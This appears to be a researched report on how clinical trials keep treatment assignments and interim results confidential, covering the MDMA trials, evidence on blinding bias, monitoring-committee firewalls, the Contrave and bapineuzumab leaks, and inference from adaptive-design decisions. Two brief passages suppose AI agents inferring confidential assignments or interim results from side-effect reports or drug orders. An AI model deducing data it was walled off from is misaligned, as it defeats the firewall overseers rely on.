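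To infer a patient's treatment from side effects, an observer needs a rough idea of how often those effects occur with each treatment. Nobody has these rates for the trial in progress, but earlier trials of the same drug usually provide an estimate. An AI agent that sorts side-effect reports would have these effects in its context and might know published rates from its training, so it could infer who received which treatment without opening the code.

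### What the FDA did about MDMA

The FDA had told the company in 2016 that participants would probably be able to tell MDMA from placebo, according to the agency's briefing document for its advisers (FDA, 2024). It suggested comparing MDMA with a low dose of the same drug, or with niacin, a vitamin that has noticeable physical effects. The company objected that low doses had made some earlier participants more anxious and that niacin might worsen PTSD symptoms. The FDA eventually accepted an inactive placebo, provided that independent assessors who didn't know the assignments scored the symptoms, but it warned that it still had concerns. It also suggested the survey of guesses.

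By 2024 the agency was describing such studies as "nearly impossible to blind". It thought the staff who sat with participants during sessions could probably also tell which treatment they had received. It noted that the placebo arm had improved, so disappointment had apparently not made those patients worse. Expectation was more likely to have inflated the result in the MDMA arm, where almost everyone knew what they had taken.

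Flameling, Aday and van Elk (2023), in *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research*, were not convinced by Mitchell and colleagues' arguments that expectation played a limited part. Mitchell and colleagues had pointed out that the two arms' results had not diverged after the first session, that not everyone who left the placebo arm did so straight after that session, and that some participants guessed their treatment wrong. The late divergence is the best of these arguments, but the first session used a lower dose than the later two, which may have weakened both the drug's effect and participants' certainty about which treatment they had received.

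In June 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show MDMA to be effective for PTSD, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), many who voted no on effectiveness cited functional unblinding, poorly managed expectations and selection bias. The two who voted yes shared the concern about blinding but thought the effect too large to dismiss.

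The FDA refused approval that August and asked for another large trial, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lykos will ask FDA to reconsider its decision*. The agency published its letter to Lykos in September 2025. Besides unblinding, the problems included unreported side effects related to abuse of the drug and a lack of long-term data, according to HCPLive (2025). The passage quoted in The Microdose's *FDA makes public its letter to Lykos* links blinding to recruitment, because people who have taken MDMA before are more likely to recognise it and to expect it to help.

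The MDMA survey has the same weakness as the vitamin C questionnaire. Participants guessed after treatment had ended, and 87% of the MDMA arm said they guessed from a positive mental or emotional effect. That might mean the drug's immediate effects or an improvement in their PTSD. Statisticians have indices for scoring such guesses but disagree about what the scores mean.

### How much lost blinding distorts results

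The vitamin C and MDMA trials show that people can work out who received which treatment, but not how much this changes the results. Hróbjartsson and his colleagues compared how blinded and unblinded assessors judged outcomes in the same trials, and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefits of treatment. In 2020, the large MetaBLIND study instead compared blinded trials with separate unblinded ones and found no difference on average.

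Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of the question, covering both methods. They express the distortion as a ratio of odds ratios. A value below 1 means the benefit looks larger without blinding. For example, if blinded assessors find an odds ratio of 0.80 for a bad outcome, a value of 0.86 means unblinded assessors would find about 0.69.

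| Who was not blinded | What researchers compared | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Blinded and unblinded assessment in the same trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Assessors | Separate trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Assessors | Separate trials, adjusted for other differences | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |
| Patients | Separate trials | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96) |
| Patients | Separate trials, adjusted for other differences | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.35) |

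Both kinds of result can be right. When researchers compare assessors within a trial, the patients, drug and outcome are the same, so little except the assessor's knowledge can explain a difference. Separate trials differ in many other ways. For instance, those that skip blinding may also conceal assignments badly, which separately exaggerates benefits. Once researchers adjust for such differences, the apparent effect of blinding shrinks, but the estimate also becomes much less precise. Each adjusted figure above comes from a single study, and the one for assessors is compatible with both no exaggeration and a 12% exaggeration.

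A trial can also be labeled "blinded" even though most participants knew their treatment. The MDMA trial is one example, and a researcher sorting trials by their published descriptions would put it in the blinded group. If many supposedly blinded trials are like this, comparing them with openly unblinded ones will understate the effect of real blinding.

Averages can also hide differences between kinds of trial. An assessor who knows which treatment a patient received can easily affect a pain score but can't do much to a death count. Yet Pitre and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at subjective outcomes, so this explanation has less support than one might expect. The field may matter too. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* pooled 224 dental and oral health trials and found that benefits looked larger where neither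 patients nor assessors were blinded, by 0.19 standard deviations, roughly the size of a small treatment effect. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that estimates of harm also shifted, by about a third, when participants were not blinded.

The within-trial comparisons seem the most trustworthy, and they suggest a modest but real distortion when assessors know the treatment. The evidence on patients is weaker. None of this evidence can be used to correct the results of a single trial, such as the MDMA one, because the distortion in that trial may be far from the average.

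### Countermeasures and what they cost

The simplest precaution is a placebo that looks, smells and tastes like the drug. Hróbjartsson and colleagues ask planners to describe in the protocol how similar the treatments are. The makers of ColdZyme, a treatment for colds, were more careful than the NIH team had been. In the trial reported in *ColdZyme® reduces viral load and upper respiratory tract infection duration*, the placebo had the same flavour and packaging, and 61% of survey respondents said they didn't know which they had taken. The guesses of the rest were much the same in both arms. Matching takes time and money, and it doesn't hide effects that begin after the patient swallows the dose. Hemilä and Chalker describe a vitamin C trial in which participants guessed better than chance even though the placebo was indistinguishable, apparently because of how they felt.

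An active placebo, which causes similar sensations without treating the disease, deals with some of those effects. Niacin would have been the active placebo in the MDMA trials. The drawback is that patients put up with side effects for no expected benefit. A low dose of the real drug has a further drawback, because it may help or harm the comparison group and so change the difference the trial is meant to measure. The company's objections in 2016 were perhaps self-interested, but not unreasonable. It kept the inactive placebo and did not get approval.

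When patients can't be kept blind, organisers can still keep the assessors blind. In the MDMA trial, a central pool of assessors interviewed participants by video, and no assessor interviewed the same participant twice. The assessors didn't know the trial's design, how many sessions a participant had completed or what side effects the participant had experienced. The organisers told participants to keep their guesses to themselves, and told assessors to avoid talks and papers about the treatment. These measures required extra staff, training and supervision, and they couldn't solve the main problem, because the assessors were scoring symptoms described by participants who knew which treatment they had received.

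Assessors can lose their blinding by accident, so organisers need a plan for that. *Efficacy of Diet on Quality of life in Multiple Sclerosis (EDQ-MS)* describes a dietary trial that records the date and circumstances of each accident and has another assessor take over that participant. This works only if the trial has a spare assessor and people admit their mistakes.

Some staff have to know which patients receive which treatment, but organisers can restrict what else those staff do. *Efficacy and safety of Xuebijing injection and its influence on immunomodulation* describes a Chinese trial of an injection for lung disease. The nurses who dispense the treatment know what it is, so they take no part in collecting or analysing data. A light-blocking infusion set hides the liquid from the patients.

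The MDMA trial used a similar separation for its results. The assessors stored their scores in a separate database that hospital and company staff couldn't see. Even a therapist who correctly guessed every patient's treatment couldn't use those scores to compare the arms. But therapists spent whole days with the patients and could see for themselves how they were doing.

Withholding laboratory values has the most direct drawback, because doctors use them to care for patients. If a cholesterol result would unblind the treating doctor, the laboratory can send it to a separate physician who steps in only when a value is dangerous. The trial then has to pay for that physician, and the treating doctor works without information she would normally have. Protecting the blind can also make side effects harder to judge. In the MDMA trial, investigators did not assess whether ordinary side effects were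 due to the drug, and the trial instead compared how often they occurred in each arm. That comparison works for common effects such as nausea, but it is little use for one that occurs in a single patient. The trial made an exception for serious events, and so does WISE. When a patient at another hospital has a serious adverse event, the chief investigator of WISE learns her treatment in order to judge whether it was the cause.

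## How do trials keep interim results from the people running them, and what happened when results got out?

A data monitoring committee (DMC), usually a handful of outside clinicians and statisticians, reviews a trial's interim results. A set of rules called a firewall keeps those results with the committee and its statistician, and away from the people running the trial.

FDA regulations require a DMC only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires one for any multi-site trial it funds whose treatments may put participants at risk (Eckstein, 2019, *Assessing the legal duty to use or disclose interim data*). Eckstein cites a review of 294 trials published in six leading medical journals in 2014, about 81% of which probably had a DMC.

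The FDA's 2024 guidance on these committees is still a draft. *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, from Advarra, a company that sells trial services, describes it as neither final nor in effect, and the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among its 2026 entries up to late October. Once finalised, the draft will replace guidance from 2006, but neither version is binding.

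### How the firewall works

The sponsor and the committee first agree on a written charter. It covers who sits on the committee, who may attend which part of a meeting, which analyses the members will receive, who prepares and stores the reports, and what the committee may recommend. The FDA wants every member to have agreed to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient joins, because people who wrote the rules after seeing results could tailor the rules to those results. For the same reason, the committee should not redesign the trial once it has seen unblinded data, though it may apply a change that the protocol planned in advance, such as dropping one of several doses.

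An independent statistician prepares the comparison of the arms and presents it to the committee, but doesn't vote. The committee also has its own statistician, who is a voting member. The FDA thinks interim results are most secure if the person preparing the comparison works outside the sponsor and takes no part in discussions about changing the trial. But an outsider may know the trial less well and miss an oddity that the sponsor's statistician would recognise. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, described this arrangement as still controversial but considered it an important protection.

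Committee meetings usually have an open session and a closed one. Sponsor staff and investigators can attend the open session, which covers topics such as recruitment, dropouts and late paperwork. They then leave, and the committee and the independent statistician discuss the results by treatment arm. The written report has the same two parts, and the sponsor receives only the open one. The committee takes separate minutes for each session and keeps the closed-session minutes to itself until the trial is over, when the FDA may ask for them.

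After the meeting, the committee sends the sponsor a recommendation. If it wants no changes, it may say only that it "recommends that the trial continue as designed". If it wants a change, it should explain why and release only the minimum data the sponsor needs to decide. The sponsor may reject the advice and continue the trial, so the FDA suggests that the sponsor also limit who sees those data internally.

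Several other groups work on the trial during this time, and each sees something different.

| Group | What it may see during the trial |
|---|---|
| DMC and independent statistician | Benefits and harms in each arm |
| Sponsor's trial staff and steering committee | Totals for all patients together, such as recruitment and overall event rates |
| Safety review body | Treatments of patients with particular side effects, but no data on benefit |
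| Panel that decides whether an event was, say, a heart attack | Individual cases, with the treatment hidden |
| Ethics board | Blinded data, and the committee's recommendations |

Labelling the treatments A and B does not make a comparison safe to share, and the FDA treats results labelled this way as unblinded. Suppose a report lists 30 deaths in arm A and 18 in arm B, and shows that nausea is four times as common in B. Anyone who knows that the drug causes nausea can tell that B is the drug and that fewer patients taking it have died. Even without the nausea figures, the death totals would suggest that the treatments differ, and in an unblinded trial doctors could compare those totals with what they had seen in their own patients to try to identify the arms.

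Practice is looser than the guidance. In *Survey of professional views on sharing interim results*, 104 of 207 respondents had worked with a charter that explicitly allowed some interim information to be shared outside the committee. This was most often the event rate for both arms combined, which can still help outsiders deduce more than the committee intended.

Sponsors sometimes ask for a summary that seems harmless but would reveal interim results. *Maintaining confidentiality of interim data to enhance trial integrity and credibility* (Fleming, Sharples and colleagues, 2008) describes a Canadian trial of warfarin whose public funder was deciding whether to keep paying for it. The funder asked for the trial's conditional power, the probability that it would end with a positive result if the current trend continued. That figure depends on the current difference between the arms, so the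 funder could have inferred from a high value that warfarin was ahead. The committee refused. The trial's leaders then asked other experienced trialists whether a sponsor should get such a figure on request. More than two dozen replied, and all said no.

### Why early results mislead

An early comparison rests on few events, so chance affects it more. When two arms are the same size and have had similar numbers of events, a standard approximation gives the random error:

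standard error of log(relative risk) ≈ 2 ÷ √(total number of events)

With a quarter of the planned events, the error is therefore twice as large as it will be at the end.

Checking interim results repeatedly makes false positives more likely. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a committee treats a result as real if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. The committee has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the drug has an effect if it checks once, and about a 14% chance if it checks five times at even intervals. If it stops the trial when the results look most impressive, it will also tend to overestimate the benefit, because standout results are usually partly due to luck.

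Trials deal with this by setting stopping boundaries, which require much stronger evidence to stop early than to stop later. Eckstein describes the boundaries in a trial of NewLink Genetics' pancreatic cancer vaccine. To stop for benefit at the first look, after 222 deaths, the committee needed a difference that chance would produce only 0.4% of the time. The threshold rose to 1.9% at the second look and 4.3% at the last, after 444 deaths. Boundaries for harm are usually less strict, since most people would want less proof before protecting patients from a dangerous drug.

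In the VALUE trial, more than 15,000 people with high blood pressure received either valsartan or amlodipine. Fleming and colleagues compare the results after a little over two years with the final results three years later. A relative risk above 1 means the event was more common with valsartan.

| Event | Relative risk in August 2000 (number of events) | Relative risk in December 2003 (number of events) |
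|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.25 (319) | 1.02 (1,659) |
| Heart attack | 1.33 (178) | 1.17 (682) |
| Stroke | 1.34 (216) | 1.14 (603) |
| Hospital stay for heart failure | 0.92 (216) | 0.88 (754) |

In 2000, valsartan seemed to raise the risk of death by a quarter. By the end of the trial, that difference had almost disappeared, and diabetes was less common among people on valsartan. The early differences in heart attacks and strokes were in the same direction as the final ones, but about twice as large.

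Sometimes a committee has to judge whether a striking result is believable. In a leukaemia trial that Eckstein describes, interim reviews suggested that a fifth course of chemotherapy greatly improved survival compared with four. The committee thought the benefit was too large to be medically plausible and noticed that relapses had not fallen to match. It let the trial continue, and by the end there was no difference in survival.

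### Why the committee itself should not be blinded

The FDA advises against having a committee watch for harm without knowing which arm has the drug or whether the drug works, because the committee has to weigh harms against benefits. Suppose a committee sees only that a heart drug has caused ten extra serious bleeds. It can't judge whether to stop the trial. The trial should probably continue if the drug has also prevented forty deaths, but ten bleeds may be reason enough to stop if it has prevented none.

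Some sponsors offer the data on benefit only if the committee asks for them. *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments*, from the consultancy Cytel, points out that the sponsor then learns from the request that the committee is worried about safety. Cytel recommends including the data in every report, so that the committee never has to ask.

Because committee members know so much, the FDA also keeps them away from other work on the trial. For example, blinded assessors, not committee members, should decide whether an unclear event counts as a heart attack. Members should not have continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, or strong, well-known views about the treatment.

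### The case against secrecy

The monitoring committee for a trial of tamoxifen knew for at least a year that the drug was preventing breast cancer, while the women in the trial did not know. Almost 14,000 healthy women at high risk of the disease received either tamoxifen or a placebo. According to Eckstein, the committee first saw results in March 1995, when 70 women on placebo and 36 on tamoxifen had developed breast cancer. The difference was not large enough to cross the stopping boundary. By March 1997 tamoxifen had roughly halved the rate of invasive cancer, a difference that chance would produce about once in 100,000 trials. The committee voted to continue the trial to learn more about long-term side effects, and recommended stopping only in March 1998.

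Tamoxifen was already on sale as a treatment for breast cancer, so a woman who knew the results could have left the trial and asked her doctor for it. Eckstein thinks many women would have been less willing to stay if they had known.

The Heart Protection Study, which tested a cholesterol-lowering drug, raised a similar problem. Its committee was to alert the organisers only if it saw "proof beyond reasonable doubt", judged by deaths from any cause. By the second year, strokes, heart attacks and similar events had fallen by 30% in the treated group, far more than chance would explain, but these did not count towards the stopping rule. Two commentators, Migrino and Topol, argued that they should have.

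Lilford and colleagues went further in 2001 and argued that interim data should be public. They wrote that keeping patients ignorant for the sake of future patients used people merely as a means, which Kant had forbidden.

Fleming and colleagues, who were serving together on a trial's monitoring committee when they wrote their reply, reject this. They argue that unreliable data are not knowledge, so withholding them does not keep anyone ignorant. Many patients also join a trial partly to help find a reliable answer, and a committee that let the trial collapse would fail those patients too.

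The reply is convincing for results like VALUE's in 2000, which would have misled patients. It is much less convincing for the tamoxifen trial in 1997, when the committee had solid evidence on the main question and was waiting for other data. Waiting was defensible because healthy women need to know a drug's long-term risks before taking it for years. But the women in the trial might have weighed those risks differently, and they had no say. Eckstein notes that a committee that continues a trial past a stopping boundary doesn't have to tell the FDA or the ethics board, so nobody outside can question the decision at the time.

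Fleming and colleagues also describe a kidney cancer trial in which early disclosure may have helped some patients. Interim results showed that the drug sorafenib slowed tumour growth. After their release, the organisers let patients on placebo switch to the drug, so the trial never clearly established whether sorafenib prolonged life. Fleming and colleagues count this as a harm to science, but a patient on placebo with an advancing cancer may well have preferred the switch.

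### What the courts have said

Some American laws appear to favour disclosing interim results. Under federal rules, consent forms should, where appropriate, include a promise to tell participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to stay in the trial. Negligence law could require researchers to act on signs of danger, and securities law forbids listed companies to mislead investors.

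Courts have rarely used legal duties to disclose to override the confidentiality of interim data. In a 2018 search, Eckstein found 21 US cases in which someone claimed that trial organisers should have disclosed or acted on interim data. Patients or participants brought only four of them, and most of the rest were investors' lawsuits. She concludes that duties to disclose exist in theory but that courts will seldom enforce them.

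One reason to keep results from researchers is that they can't disclose what they don't know. In a Maryland trial of a drug for children with moderate lead poisoning, the institute running it learned a child's blood lead level only if it passed a set threshold. A former participant sued, citing an earlier case in which the same institute had known children's lead levels and, according to the families, had not told them promptly. The appeals court ruled that this trial was different because its blinded design had kept the results from the researchers.

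This is a sensible reading of the facts, but it also means institutions are legally better off not knowing. The committee members do know, and no one had sued any of them when Eckstein wrote. Ellenberg had warned in 2012 that sponsors had not dealt adequately with the risk of such lawsuits.

Investors have also sued over a company's optimism about interim results it could not see. After each of the first two interim analyses in NewLink's vaccine trial, the committee told the company only that the trial should continue. The company announced this and expressed hope for the vaccine. At the end of the trial, patients who had received the vaccine had survived three months less than those who had not, and investors accused the company of fraud.

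### The Light Study

Contrave is a weight-loss drug developed by Orexigen, a small California company. Earlier trials had found that it raised heart rate and blood pressure, so the FDA required a large trial, the Light Study, to check whether it caused heart attacks, strokes and similar events. To avoid delaying the drug for years, the agency agreed to an early look at the results after a quarter of the planned number of events had occurred. If those results ruled out a doubling of risk, Contrave could go on sale while the trial continued. The final results would then have to rule out a 40% increase in risk.

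This arrangement required an exception to the firewall, because Orexigen had to submit the early results to the FDA. The most detailed public account is in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in a lawsuit by investors. The court was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so it recited facts alleged in the investors' complaint without finding them proved.

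A written data-access plan allowed only Orexigen employees who needed the early results for the company's FDA filings to see them. The committee gave the company the results in November 2013. They showed 59 cardiovascular events among patients on placebo and 35 among those on Contrave, or 41% fewer. Nobody had expected the drug to protect the heart. When the trial's leaders asked who knew the results, Orexigen listed more than 100 people with a financial interest in the study. Eckstein, citing the FDA's review of the drug, says they included members of the company's board.

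The FDA demanded a new trial because it no longer trusted this one to settle the question. It also made four executives sign an agreement not to disclose the results again, and a second plan cut the number of employees with access. In June 2014, FDA officials warned the company that the early results were highly uncertain and likely to change.

Less than a month later, one of the four executives filed a patent application that contained the results. Patent applications start out confidential, but Orexigen later asked the patent office to publish this one. The office published it on March 3, 2015, and the company described the results in a securities filing. Orexigen's shares, which had closed at $5.79 the day before, rose as high as $9.37 and ended the day at $7.64. Within two days, an FDA official called the company's filing misleading and likely false.

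By then the trial had reached half of its planned events, and the apparent benefit was gone. *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* (2016), from the cardiology news service TCTMD, gives the totals at the second look as 102 events on placebo and 90 on Contrave. Subtracting the first-look totals from these gives the number of events in each group between the two looks.

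| Period | Placebo | Contrave | Contrave compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the first look | 59 | 35 | 41% fewer |
| Between the looks | about 43 | about 55 | 28% more |
| Up to the second look | 102 | 90 | 12% fewer |

The middle row is approximate, because reviewers may have reclassified some early events. It doesn't show that Contrave was harmful either. If the drug had no effect, a split as uneven as 43 and 55 would turn up about one time in four. A split as uneven as the one at the first look would turn up less than 2% of the time, but that still wouldn't have met the 0.4% threshold that NewLink's committee used at its first look, even though that look came after half the planned deaths.

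In late March 2015 the steering committee voted unanimously to halt the trial. Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the study, told TCTMD that the committee had not wanted to stop but had no choice. Contrave was now on sale, so patients who had read about a 41% reduction could leave the trial and buy it, and doctors would hesitate to enrol anyone who might get a placebo.

Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA official, and Bruce Psaty disagreed in an editorial, suggesting that the researchers could have published the second interim results to correct the first and then continued the trial. They called the idea unconventional, but another committee had done something close to it in 1994, in a trial of the drug ganciclovir in people with HIV. According to Fleming and colleagues, a rival trial had just reported a large benefit. The committee's own data did not support this, so it had letters sent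 to patients and doctors saying so, without giving the full results. Its trial finished a year later and found no clear benefit. That committee had an easier problem in one respect, because the misleading news came from another trial, but the precedent still suggests that the Light Study might have been able to continue.

When researchers analysed the final data, with 64% of the planned events, they still found no difference between the arms. They could rule out a doubling of risk but not a 40% increase, so the trial failed to answer its main question. Nissen's team had to start a second trial.

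According to the complaint, Orexigen's executives told investors on May 8, 2015, weeks after the vote, that the study was continuing. Nissen announced the halt four days later. The appeals court revived part of the investors' case against the executives after Orexigen had filed for bankruptcy.

Sharfstein proposed that investigators send early results straight to the FDA, bypassing the company. That would have prevented this leak. But Nissen noted that two diabetes drugs, saxagliptin and alogliptin, had reached the market through the same kind of early look without trouble.

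### The bapineuzumab case

In 2008 the companies Elan and Wyeth were testing bapineuzumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Sidney Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the trial's safety monitoring committee. He also earned about $1,000 an hour talking to investors through a firm that connects them with experts. One of his clients was Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at an affiliate of the hedge fund SAC Capital, which owned a large stake in both companies.

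Gilman and Martoma had about 42 paid consultations. Gilman's contracts forbade him to reveal confidential information, but he gave Martoma safety results from the committee's meetings. He also told Martoma when the committee would meet, so that Martoma could book a call for soon afterwards.

The most valuable disclosure came after the trial had ended. In July 2008 the companies chose Gilman to present the results at a conference, so they showed him for the first time how well the drug had worked. The results were disappointing. Gilman told Martoma within days, and Martoma then visited him in Michigan to go through the slides. SAC sold its shares and bet against both companies. Elan's share price began to fall when Gilman gave his talk on July 29 and was down about 42% by the end of the next day. The US Securities and Exchange Commission put the hedge fund's profits and avoided losses at $276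 million.

A jury convicted Martoma of securities fraud and conspiracy in 2014. The judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. Gilman testified against Martoma under a non-prosecution agreement and paid about $234,000 to settle the commission's case. Martoma's firm, SAC, had settled for more than $600 million in 2013 and pleaded guilty later that year to insider trading by several of its employees.

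Gilman and Orexigen both received the results legitimately and then passed them on, so stronger protection against unauthorized access would not have prevented either leak. Giving the results to fewer people would have helped with Contrave, where the access plan called for a small team but more than 100 people found out.

A case like Gilman's is harder to prevent, because a committee needs a chairman who knows the results. Screening for conflicts of interest might have caught him, but only if it covered work for investors such as hedge funds, not just ties to the sponsor and its competitors. He also didn't have to see the results on benefit as early as he did. The companies gave them to him about two weeks before the conference, while he was still taking calls from an investor.

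### Trials whose own leaders looked

Interim results can damage a trial even if only the participating doctors see them. In the 1970s, the organisers of a Toronto trial of radiotherapy before surgery for rectal cancer routinely showed interim results to the doctors taking part. Fleming and colleagues report that the early figures suggested no benefit. The doctors lost interest, and the trial ended with only 125 patients. A later, more reliable trial confirmed that the treatment did not help. That trial was also needed to disprove the Toronto team's claim that one group of patients benefited.

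ADAPT, an NIH-sponsored trial, tested whether either of the painkillers naproxen and celecoxib could prevent Alzheimer's disease. In December 2004, another trial found that celecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. ADAPT's steering committee, which would normally stay blinded, then looked at the trial's own interim data, stopped the trial, and announced concerns about both drugs.

Fleming and colleagues, citing a personal communication, say the monitoring committee had disagreed with the decision. There was outside evidence against celecoxib, but earlier randomised trials had not implicated naproxen, and the excess of heart problems among ADAPT's naproxen patients could easily have arisen by chance. The announcement nevertheless turned many people against naproxen.

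## What can be deduced from decisions and totals that everyone may see?

A firewall lets only the monitoring committee see how the trial's arms compare, but the committee has to advise the sponsor, and hospitals, suppliers and investors can see what the sponsor does next. Many of them also see totals for all patients combined. They can sometimes infer the hidden comparison from these decisions and totals.

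### Working back from a sample size

The protocol of an adaptive trial allows planned changes partway through, based on interim results. For example, if the drug's effect looks smaller than expected, the trial may recruit more patients so that it can still detect the effect. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, endorsed a draft guideline on such trials in June 2025. The guideline, published in the United States as FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), warns that anyone who knows both the rule for changing the sample size and the new size can infer the interim effect.

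The FDA lists the text as a draft that is not for implementation. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* reports that ICH's members adopted a different final guideline, on good clinical practice, at their June 2026 meeting. They scheduled their next meeting for November.

Suppose a trial compares a blood-pressure drug with a placebo in two equal arms, and patients' results vary with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the usual unit of blood pressure. At the interim analysis, a statistician recalculates how many patients the trial needs, treating the interim effect as the true one. The answer may be any whole number from 400 to 800. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the standard formula gives:

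total patients ≈ 3,140 ÷ (effect in mmHg)²

If the sponsor then announces a new target of 550 patients, anyone who knows the rule can calculate the interim effect from that number, even though the announcement contains no results. The effect was √(3,140 ÷ 550), or 2.39 mmHg to two decimal places. Only the highest and lowest possible targets are less revealing, so a target of 800 shows only that the effect was about 2 mmHg or less.

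Such leaks can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A choice among 401 possible sizes can reveal up to log₂(401) bits, or about 8.6. If the rule allows only two sizes, 400 and 800, the choice reveals at most 1 bit.

These limits are averages, and a surprising decision reveals more than an expected one. If everyone thought there was a 90% chance that the trial would stay at 400 and a 10% chance that it would grow to 800, the decision reveals 0.47 bits on average, but a jump to 800 reveals 3.3 bits. Bits also don't measure how valuable the information is. An investor may care about a single bit, whether the drug is ahead, and have little use for the second decimal place of the estimated effect.

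### Hiding the rule and the new number

The drafters' main remedy is a coarse rule, under which a wide range of interim results leads to the same change. This makes the trial less efficient. For example, the two-size rule might keep the blood-pressure trial at 400 patients if the effect is at least 2.8 mmHg and otherwise raise it to 800. With an effect of 2.4 mmHg, about 545 patients would be enough, so the rule would recruit about 255 more than necessary.

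The European drug industry's federation, EFPIA, raised this objection when regulators asked for comments on the draft guideline. In its response, included in the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received* (2026), the federation wanted the guideline to acknowledge that limiting leaks may mean enrolling too many or too few patients, or keeping some of them on a dose that appears to be less effective. That seems right, since extra patients take on the burdens and risks of a trial partly to limit what outsiders can deduce.

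The rule itself can also be kept secret. The drafters suggest putting its details in a confidential appendix to the monitoring committee's charter, which only designated sponsor staff outside the trial team could read. EFPIA strongly supported this but reported that the European system for submitting trial applications already causes problems that unblind sponsor staff. A secret appendix also offers less protection if the rule is conventional enough for an experienced statistician to guess.

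The drafters' third suggestion is to keep the new sample size from the hospitals. After an increase, the sponsor could tell them only that the trial has not yet reached its recruitment target, or give each hospital or region its own target. The FDA's existing guidance contains the same idea, according to *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*. EFPIA said this meant giving a "made up" reason and doubted that it was ethical. The European cancer research organisation EORTC asked how it could work, since a new sample size would probably require a protocol amendment that goes to local ethics committees.

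The ethical objection is weaker if the protocol states from the start that the trial's size may change, and gives the maximum change. The message to hospitals is then true, and they know that the sponsor is leaving something out. EORTC's practical objection is harder to answer. Someone also has to order enough of the drug, and the drafters accept that supply must still work whatever the sponsor hides. In the invented company with five agents, the investor-communications agent could infer from the size of a drug order alone that the trial might stop early.

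Some adaptations are visible to staff. If a trial drops one of its two doses, every hospital has to stop giving that dose, and staff will conclude that it did worse or caused harm. Other trials shift the odds of assignment towards whichever treatment is doing better. If patients had an even chance of getting the drug at the start and two in three now get it, the drug is ahead. In an unblinded trial, a recruiter who keeps a log of recent assignments could estimate the new odds. The drafters therefore want such changes to happen without the sponsor's involvement and want planners to minimise what anyone can infer from them.

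One respondent, the paediatric research network c4c-S, proposed that sponsors calculate the probability that someone could infer the interim effect and show that it is below a threshold such as 5%. Measuring the leak is a good idea, but this threshold means little until someone specifies what counts as inferring the effect. If it means guessing which arm is ahead, a coin toss will be right half the time. A more useful measure would be how far a well-informed observer's estimate of the effect moves after the announcement.

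### What "continue" reveals

Even a committee's recommendation to change nothing reveals some information. EFPIA made this point about ordinary trials with planned interim analyses, where anyone who learns that the trial has continued can already infer a good deal about the interim effect.

NewLink's vaccine trial shows how much people can deduce from a decision to continue. There had been 222 deaths by the first interim analysis, so the standard error of the log relative risk was about 2 ÷ √222, or 0.13. To meet the 0.4% threshold for stopping, the death rate had to be roughly 30% lower with the vaccine. Anyone who knew the threshold and heard that the trial would continue could infer that the vaccine had probably not lowered the death rate that much.

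Suppose an investor had thought the vaccine had a 50% chance of doing nothing and a 50% chance of truly cutting the death rate by the amount needed to reach the boundary. A vaccine that good would have crossed the boundary at the first look half the time, and a useless one would almost never have crossed it.

| | Vaccine works | Vaccine does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the look | 50% | 50% |
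| Chance of hearing "continue" | 50% | almost 100% |
| Belief after hearing "continue" | 33% | 67% |

The company expressed hope about the same announcement. It may have been honest, since a smaller benefit was still possible, but the news should have made a careful reader more pessimistic. If the trial had also had a rule for stopping when it looked hopeless, "continue" would have meant that the result lay between the two boundaries, which might have reassured an investor who had feared failure.

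The inference is less reliable if the committee may depart from its stopping boundaries. The tamoxifen committee continued its trial for a year after the benefit had become clear, so an outsider who took this to mean the result was weak would have been wrong. The ICH guideline recommends that rules for stopping a hopeless trial be non-binding, so that the committee can weigh side effects and other evidence. Another benefit of this discretion is that it makes the committee's silence harder to interpret.

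### Totals for both arms together

Sponsors often see pooled data, which combine all patients without saying who received what. If the arms are the same size, the pooled event rate is the average of the two arms' rates, so:

treated rate = 2 × pooled rate − control rate

Suppose planners expected 10% of patients on placebo to have a heart attack, and the pooled rate turns out to be 7.5%. If they were right about the placebo rate, the treated rate is 5% and the drug has halved the risk. But the same pooled rate could also occur if the drug's effect were very different.

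| True control rate | Implied treated rate | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Halves the risk |
| 9% | 6% | Cuts the risk by a third |
| 7.5% | 7.5% | None |
| 6% | 9% | Raises the risk by half |

Every percentage point of error in the assumed control rate shifts the apparent difference between the arms by two points. Chance adds more uncertainty. With 1,000 patients and a true control rate of 10%, a pooled rate of 7.5% is compatible with rates in the treated arm from about 2% to 8%.

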